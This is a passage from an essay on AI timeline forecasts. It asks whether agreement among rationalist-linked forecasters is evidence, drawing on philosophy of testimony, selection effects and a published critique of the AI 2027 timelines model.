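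The concerned participants also agreed more than the sceptics did about how to interpret evidence. Their initial estimates ranged from 4% to 65%, but they all agreed that seven of the proposed events would make them less worried and that two would make them more worried. One would expect this pattern from people who share a framework and put different numbers into it. But they split over what it would mean if METR found dangerous abilities, because some thought a successful test would give society time to respond. They also split six to five on whether very fast economic growth would be a good or bad sign.

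The concerned group disagreed among themselves more than the sceptics did in percentage points, but less as a ratio. The concerned group's initial estimates spanned 61 percentage points, and the sceptics' spanned 3. The highest concerned estimate was 16 times the lowest, while the highest sceptic estimate (3%) was 30 million times the lowest (0.0000001%). Anyone who cites the spread of risk estimates as evidence of independent thinking therefore has to say which scale they are using, and why.

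### Samotsvety as a partial test

If AI experts worry more than superforecasters, it could be because superforecasters are better at forecasting and have corrected for the experts' bias. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, provides a partial test. Many of its members are superforecasters, yet its AI forecasts are closer to the community's than to those of the superforecasters in the tournament.

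After Scott Alexander singled out Samotsvety for its results in his prediction contests, a commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Metaculus had also done well, and that both groups gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. So skill at forecasting doesn't by itself lead people to low estimates. The commenter added that the sample was tiny and that community ties might explain the pattern.

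Social ties might well explain Samotsvety's forecasts, since Eli Lifland is a member of the group. Its members have also thought about AI more than most superforecasters have, which could make their forecasts better. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who worry about AI tend to study it, and through that work they meet others who share their concern.

Separating the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of community ties would require superforecasters who know a lot about AI but have no ties to the community. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration come fairly close. After a median of 80 hours' work, their median risk estimate had risen by only 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that knowing the arguments isn't enough to produce concern. But the researchers had selected them for their low estimates, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. A comparison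 among AI experts would need some without community ties, and only two of the project's sceptics were domain experts.

### Which premises do only outsiders contest?

Both sides of the adversarial collaboration thought that AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Many people outside the rationalist community therefore share its confidence, right or wrong, that human-level AI is coming.

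The two groups differ much more about what happens next. The median sceptic's date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely or might find it too expensive. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

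Narayanan and Kapoor, who suspect forecasters of sharing biases, have developed the objection about slow change into a general framework, which they restate in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In their view, AI affects the world when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and there are many steps in between. A company has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

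Forecasters inside the community, such as Alexander, also expect a delay between AI being able to do a job and doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the further premise that sufficiently capable AI can overcome the obstacles that cause this delay. They think many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also reject superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Hanson, Erdil and Kokotajlo have very different timelines, but all three expect growth far above today's once AI can do people's work.

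The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually to become capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research inside AI companies, where a model can be useful before any customer or regulator has adapted to it. They answer that AI will still need real-world data and feedback, but concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

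Their framework is hard to test with new AI models, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. But they do make some specific predictions, for example that AI won't do much better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

### What the two camps agree on

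In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop trying to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. A joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, followed in Asterisk that November. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft. Narayanan and Kapoor signed the statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author.

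The statement lists 11 points of agreement, about half of them on policy. Both camps want AI companies to be more open and governments to understand AI better, and both think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also agree that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

Much of the agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both camps expect AI to spread gradually, as other technologies have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. But they think nobody can build it in a laboratory simply by making models larger, because it depends on a system's environment as well as its design.

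Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This implies no strong AGI before about 2075, 20 years after Erdil's date for remote jobs and well after the 2026 panel's median. They are therefore outliers among outsiders, much as Erdil is inside the community. Their premises are a useful check on the community's, but treating their timeline as the typical outside view would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

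Agreement on one of the 11 points has already weakened. When the joint statement came out, all its signers thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", since their medians ranged from 2030 to 2035. Kokotajlo's latest median, which assumes that nothing slows AI down, falls just before 2029.

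## Is it a genetic fallacy to judge forecasts by their authors' community?

However much rationalist-linked forecasters disagree, their defenders can reply that the homogeneity critique commits the genetic fallacy, because when AI reaches a milestone doesn't depend on which forum a forecaster reads. This reply works against anyone who concludes that a forecast is false because of who made it. But a critic can also draw the weaker conclusion that the forecasters' agreement adds little evidence because they learned from one another, or that their judgement deserves less trust because their community attracts people who already share its views. Neither conclusion commits the fallacy if the facts behind it are right.

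### What makes an argument from origin fallacious

*Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a short reference chapter, describes the mistake as arguing for a conclusion "based solely on origin". Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, writes that the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. In the older sense, for which he cites Cohen and Nagel's 1934 logic textbook, it means confusing a scientific theory's logical structure with the history of how people arrived at it. For example, a chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but the dream isn't evidence for or against the idea, which other chemists have to test by experiment.

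The genetic fallacy overlaps with the ad hominem argument, which attacks a person instead of a claim, as when someone answers Kokotajlo's timeline by calling him an alarmist. But the genetic fallacy doesn't require an attack on anyone, although textbooks often treat it as a kind of ad hominem. For example, someone who dismisses an intelligence explosion because the idea appears in science fiction is arguing only from the idea's origin.

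Klement thinks textbooks are too quick to condemn all reasoning about where beliefs come from. If a person with good eyesight believes a cat is on a mat because they see it there in daylight from a few feet away, the belief's origin is an excellent reason to think it true. Arguing from a belief's origin that it is false is harder. A magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is a terrible source of beliefs, yet it is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from the toy removes a reason to hold it but doesn't make it likely to be false. A belief's origin does that only if the source is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces many more false beliefs than true ones.

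To infer from a forecaster's community that AGI won't arrive by 2035, a critic would therefore need to show that the community is usually wrong about such things, and that it errs by expecting too much too soon. The resolved questions don't show this. For instance, respondents to AI Digest's survey badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Klement does mention one anti-reliable source that resembles a forecaster, an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about someone's life. Such predictions usually fail because a detailed claim can be wrong in so many ways. For the same reason, a prediction that AGI will arrive in exactly November 2028 is probably false, whoever makes it. But Kokotajlo's median of November 2028 means only that he thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive before then as after.

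### Replying to an argument from agreement

People often cite agreement among forecasters as evidence in its own right, sometimes before critics have brought up the forecasts' origins. They argue that many able people have studied AI and expect AGI soon, and that the best explanation is that the evidence supports that expectation. This is an argument from the origin of a belief to its truth. Klement calls it self-referential abduction (abduction is reasoning to the best explanation), and gives the example of arguing that physical objects must exist because their existence best explains why nearly everyone believes in them.

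The natural way to answer such an argument is to offer another explanation of the belief. In Klement's example, someone argues that historical Christianity is true because so many people have believed it, and a critic replies that pressure to conform better explains why they did. The reply is legitimate, even though it looks like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the original argument already relied on the belief's origins. If the reply succeeds, it removes one argument for the belief without showing that the belief is false.

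Much of the homogeneity critique has this form. Sarma and colleagues say that surveys, markets and models independently support earlier dates. A critic who replies that the same people read the same reports is disputing that independence, which isn't a fallacy. But the critic has to show that shared reading explains the agreement, because suggesting an alternative explanation doesn't make it the better one.

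### What ten endorsements are worth

How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on how people came to agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who can't follow a technical dispute and wonders whether to side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them.

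His general condition concerns a second expert who agrees with the first. The agreement is extra evidence only if

P(second believes it | first believes it and it is true) > P(second believes it | first believes it and it is false)

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the second expert agrees 80% of the time whether or not the first is right, the agreement adds no evidence.

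Suppose ten forecasters endorse a claim, and each endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they reached their views independently, a reader should multiply the odds of the claim by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If nine of them copied the first, the reader should multiply the odds by only 3. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 100 would be nearly certain of the claim in the first case, at about 590 to 1, but would think it only about 3% likely in the second.

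The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who rely on others often use their own judgement too. Zach Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize) discusses her argument in *Belief Dependence*, using a story about a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer only if it passes his own check, which accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. If Beth is right five times out of six, the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1. Because a right answer is twice as likely as a wrong one to pass the check, Chad's agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1, even though he got the answer from her.

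Checks like Chad's can make a large difference to the ten endorsements. In the middle two rows below, the other nine forecasters always accept a true claim.

| How the other nine came to agree with the first | Multiply the odds by |
| --- | --- |
| They formed their views independently | 59,049 |
| Each made a separate check that would catch a false claim half the time | 1,536 |
| They all relied on the same check, which would catch a false claim half the time | 6 |
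| They copied without checking | 3 |

Goldman's condition covers these cases, and he says that a second expert's agreement counts if that expert considered objections the first had missed. Philosophers still dispute the general principle. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For AI forecasts, the practical question is whether the people who agreed would have noticed a mistake.

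People who defer sometimes check the source but not the answer. In another version of the exam story, Chad checks that Beth is good at logic before copying her answer, but doesn't look at her reasoning. Zach Barnett concludes that Chad's opinion of Beth is evidence, but that his copying her answer adds nothing to it. Likewise, Cotra's deference to Ryan Greenblatt on timelines is a good reason to take him seriously, but to the extent that her date comes from his, it isn't a second estimate.

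People can also duplicate one another's judgments without copying them, or even meeting. Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one who judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When the millions say "male" and the one says "female", the odds are even, because the millions all used the same method and were certain to agree with each other.

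If two forecasters put the same numbers into the same compute-centric model, the second forecast adds little to the first. Kokotajlo and Cotra used different numbers in 2023, so each had something to add, but both relied on the model's structure. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. He thinks both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Kokotajlo and Cotra clearly decided for themselves, but someone who thinks in quite different terms, as Hanson does, adds more independence of perspective.

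### Does disagreement prove that nobody is copying?

Zach Barnett gives another example in which disagreement doesn't show independence. Chad rolls a die, and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six and copies it otherwise. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right 72% of the time. His answer adds no information for anyone who has seen hers, but someone who knew only that he was fairly reliable and sometimes disagreed with her might think he was working independently. A forecaster who took Cotra's median and moved it a few years on a whim would look independent in the same way.

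Disagreement is still evidence against wholesale copying, and a slight suspicion of copying can greatly weaken the evidence from a unanimous group. Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Ten independent forecasters would all endorse a true claim only 0.6% of the time, and a false one about once in ten million. If nine of them copy the first, all ten endorse a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a strong sign of copying. A reader who began with a 1% suspicion that the nine copied should multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 6, rather than by the 59,049 that would apply if the forecasters were certain to be independent.

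The defenders can fairly say that open disputes between forecasters make this suspicion less reasonable. But that applies only to the claims in dispute. Hanson, Erdil and Kokotajlo forecast different dates, but they agree, for instance, that AI able to do people's work would make the economy grow far faster than it does today. We can't tell from their different dates how each of them came to believe this.

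### When a community attracts people who already agree

Members of a community can share a belief without having influenced one another. In the debate over whether evolution undermines moral beliefs, philosophers use the example of a host who lets people into his party only if they already believe a certain claim. The guests' unanimity is no evidence for the claim, because they would have agreed whether or not it was true. Yet each may have excellent reasons for believing it.

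Adam's selection rule explains why the believers are in one room, but not why any of them believes. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives an example of a cause that also justifies a belief. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. By contrast, a reader might get her beliefs about Namibia from a book, then learn that the author knew nothing of the country and made everything up. The book caused her beliefs but doesn't support them. So it isn't enough for a critic to explain why forecasters expect AGI soon, since the explanation may be that they looked at good evidence.

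Selection does make the forecasters' endorsements weaker evidence for someone who can't examine their reasons, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that 30% of the people who study the case for a claim accept it if it is true, and 10% accept it if it is false. One person's acceptance then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, as before. But suppose that sceptics are less likely than believers to join the community, and that a reader meets ten members who all accept the claim and who each reached that view independently.

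| A sceptic's chance of joining, compared with a believer's | Multiply the odds for one endorsement by | Multiply the odds for ten endorsements by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 3 | 59,049 |
| Half | 2.5 | about 11,000 |
| One-tenth | 1.5 | about 75 |
| Zero | 1 | 1 |

Selection weakens the evidence here as much as copying did earlier, even though nobody has copied anyone. But selection has this effect only when it is strong. If sceptics are half as likely as others to join, the ten endorsements are still overwhelming evidence.

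Selection also makes dissent more informative. If sceptics and believers are equally likely to join, a member who rejects the claim raises the odds against it by a factor of 1.3. If sceptics are a tenth as likely to join, the factor is 2.5, because a sceptical member is then unlikely if the claim is true. A critic who believes that the community strongly selects for short timelines should therefore give unusual weight to members with long timelines, such as Erdil.

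Narayanan and Kapoor give plausible reasons to expect selection, and Lifland discounted his colleagues' views for this reason in 2021. But the right discount depends on how strong the selection is. Researchers could measure this by asking people for their timelines when they first come across the arguments, then checking who is still involved a few years later.

### Checking the argument instead of the author

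A forecaster's community matters only to readers who can't check the forecaster's reasoning and have to take their word for it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who presents it.

Few readers can check all of a forecaster's argument. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" for someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it, and he thinks such statements make up much of any expert's argument. Some of them become easy to judge with time. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Forecasts of next year's AI revenue will also be easy to check once the year is over, so a newcomer can judge a forecaster's record without understanding the model behind the forecasts.

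In mid-2025, a computational physicist examined the code and written explanation of the timelines model published with *AI 2027*, and criticised both at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. This showed how much a reader with the right skills could check. The critique is about equations and data, and would be just as good or bad if a member of the AI Futures Project had written it.

One of its main targets was the option in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, it becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The physicist pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start.

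An AI's time horizon takes 13 doublings, or roughly 34 months, to grow from 15 minutes to 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, adds 36 doublings but only about 11 months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

The physicist also found that one of the arguments for this accelerating curve was evidence against it. The forecasters had said that companies now release models sooner after training them, perhaps one month later instead of seven, and had counted this in favour of acceleration. But if the delay is shrinking, models are released closer together than they were finished, so progress measured by release dates looks faster than it was.

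Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed to remove the argument about release delays, admitted that a graph they had shared on social media misrepresented the model's typical results, and paid the physicist a $500 bounty. They kept the accelerating curve. Lifland conceded that its exact form was fairly arbitrary, but he still thought acceleration plausible and considered the argument for it stronger at long time horizons. Without acceleration, he said, the rest of their model would still give superhuman coders a better than 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He called the model the "least bad" one available. He first said that the critique would not significantly change their median, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly might.

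A dissatisfied commenter on LessWrong had come to think that the technical details mostly expressed the forecasters' intuitions. The commenter gave those intuitions some weight, because the forecasters were well informed and had a good record, but considered them a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation. Lifland mostly agreed, although he thought METR's measurements supported the model more than the commenter did. He accepted that its many adjustable settings were a reason to distrust it. He had tried not to choose settings that fitted his existing beliefs, but thought he had probably done so to some extent.

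The forecasters' community has no bearing on the arithmetic in this exchange, since anyone can add up the series and get 45 months. But nobody can derive the 10% from data, so a reader who accepts it is trusting the judgement of the people who chose it. It is then fair to ask how they reached that judgement and whether they talked each other into it.

### Arguments that nobody has written down

Even a reader who can check every existing argument can't check the ones nobody has made. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, says that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AGI is dangerous, while no community has put similar effort into the case against. He is writing about extinction, but the same could be true of arguments for short timelines.

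He quotes a discussion within Samotsvety in which someone compares AI risk to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christian belief by argument. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents. Apologists have an answer to every common objection, while their critics often haven't heard the apologists' best arguments. A fair-minded person who compares the two sides will therefore tend to find the apologists more impressive, whether or not Christianity is true.

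Goldman suggests that novices can learn something by watching experts argue. If one expert has a rebuttal to everything and the other has none, he says, the novice may reasonably take that as a sign of greater expertise. Sempere's problem makes this sign less reliable, because one side has had more people working on its answers. Goldman warns about polished debaters, but Sempere's problem would remain even if both experts were equally good at debating.

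The imbalance probably arises because sceptics leave the debate. A neuroscientist who thinks current AI methods could never match a brain, or an engineer who finds progress slow, will usually hear the case for AI risk, reject it and return to their own work. If asked why, they might give poor arguments that the community rebutted years ago. One participant in the Samotsvety discussion thought the sceptics' case might become much more competitive if they had to spend years on their arguments.

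Sempere adds that the community tends to meet its doubters one at a time. He has heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has a different objection, and that they can persuade each one by talking it through. Suppose there are twenty independent objections and the community has a good but imperfect answer to each, so that each objection should still lower the odds of the claim by 10%. A doubter who knows only one objection is right to give in almost completely, lowering the odds to 0.9 of what they were. But someone who considered all twenty should multiply the odds by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The odds would then be about seven times lower than any of the twenty converts now thinks.

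He has a similar suspicion about people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area and then become more worried about AI. He says that separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more open to all sorts of beliefs, not only true ones. Under Goldman's condition, their new worry is no evidence that AI is dangerous if the move would have caused it whether or not AI was dangerous. But some newcomers may have changed their minds for good reasons, because people who move there also meet researchers who work on the most advanced systems.

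How arguments were selected doesn't show which side is right. As someone in the Samotsvety discussion pointed out, defenders of evolution also built up many answers to creationists, and evolution is true. Sempere himself didn't dismiss the risk, giving about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He also admitted that much of his criticism was aimed at a worldview he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

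He also worried that he might have made it impossible for other people's arguments to change his mind. That danger is serious, because anyone can explain away a strong argument by supposing that an equally strong, undiscovered reply exists. It is better to look for the reply. The AI Futures Project's bounties encourage this a little, and so did the eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The sceptics in it barely changed their estimates, which suggests that they had more than quick objections.

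### The critics' own professions and interests

If sceptics leave the field, other fields will contain more than their share of them. A neuroscience department where everyone doubts that AGI is near may agree partly because people who thought otherwise left to work on AI. So when economists or neuroscientists agree that short timelines are absurd, a reader should ask how many of them have looked at the question themselves, just as one would ask about agreement on LessWrong.

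Critics can also have interests. Narayanan and Kapoor named their newsletter after the view that AI is a normal technology, so abandoning that view would be embarrassing. Deciding that AI wasn't especially dangerous would be just as awkward for the AI Futures Project. The founders of Mechanize, who attack arguments for AI doom, have a commercial interest in automation. These interests don't show that any of them is mistaken or insincere, and a critic who treats interests as decisive only on the other side is applying a double standard.

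A reader also shouldn't assume that the biases on the two sides are equally strong and ignore them both. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The funders' interests had a large, measurable effect, and nobody could have worked out its size just by observing that nonprofits have interests too.

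The title of Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) applies to everyone in this dispute. Asking where one's own belief came from can be useful even if the answer proves nothing. In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Ward (2010) asks whether critiques of a belief's origins lose their value if they are fallacious. They may not, because they can prompt people to re-examine their evidence. Lifland suspects that he shortened his timeline in 2024 partly because he was spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. That is a good reason to go back over the arguments for the shorter timeline, though it doesn't make the timeline wrong.

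People's interests can also be a reason to give their statements extra weight. An unfavourable study from a drug company is more striking than a favourable one because the company had reason to want a different result. Kokotajlo moved his median later during 2025, even though the scenario that had made his team famous had 2027 in its title. Erdil, who was known for long timelines, repeatedly shortened his. Their public positions gave both forecasters a reason not to make these changes, so it is less likely that they did so just to suit themselves.
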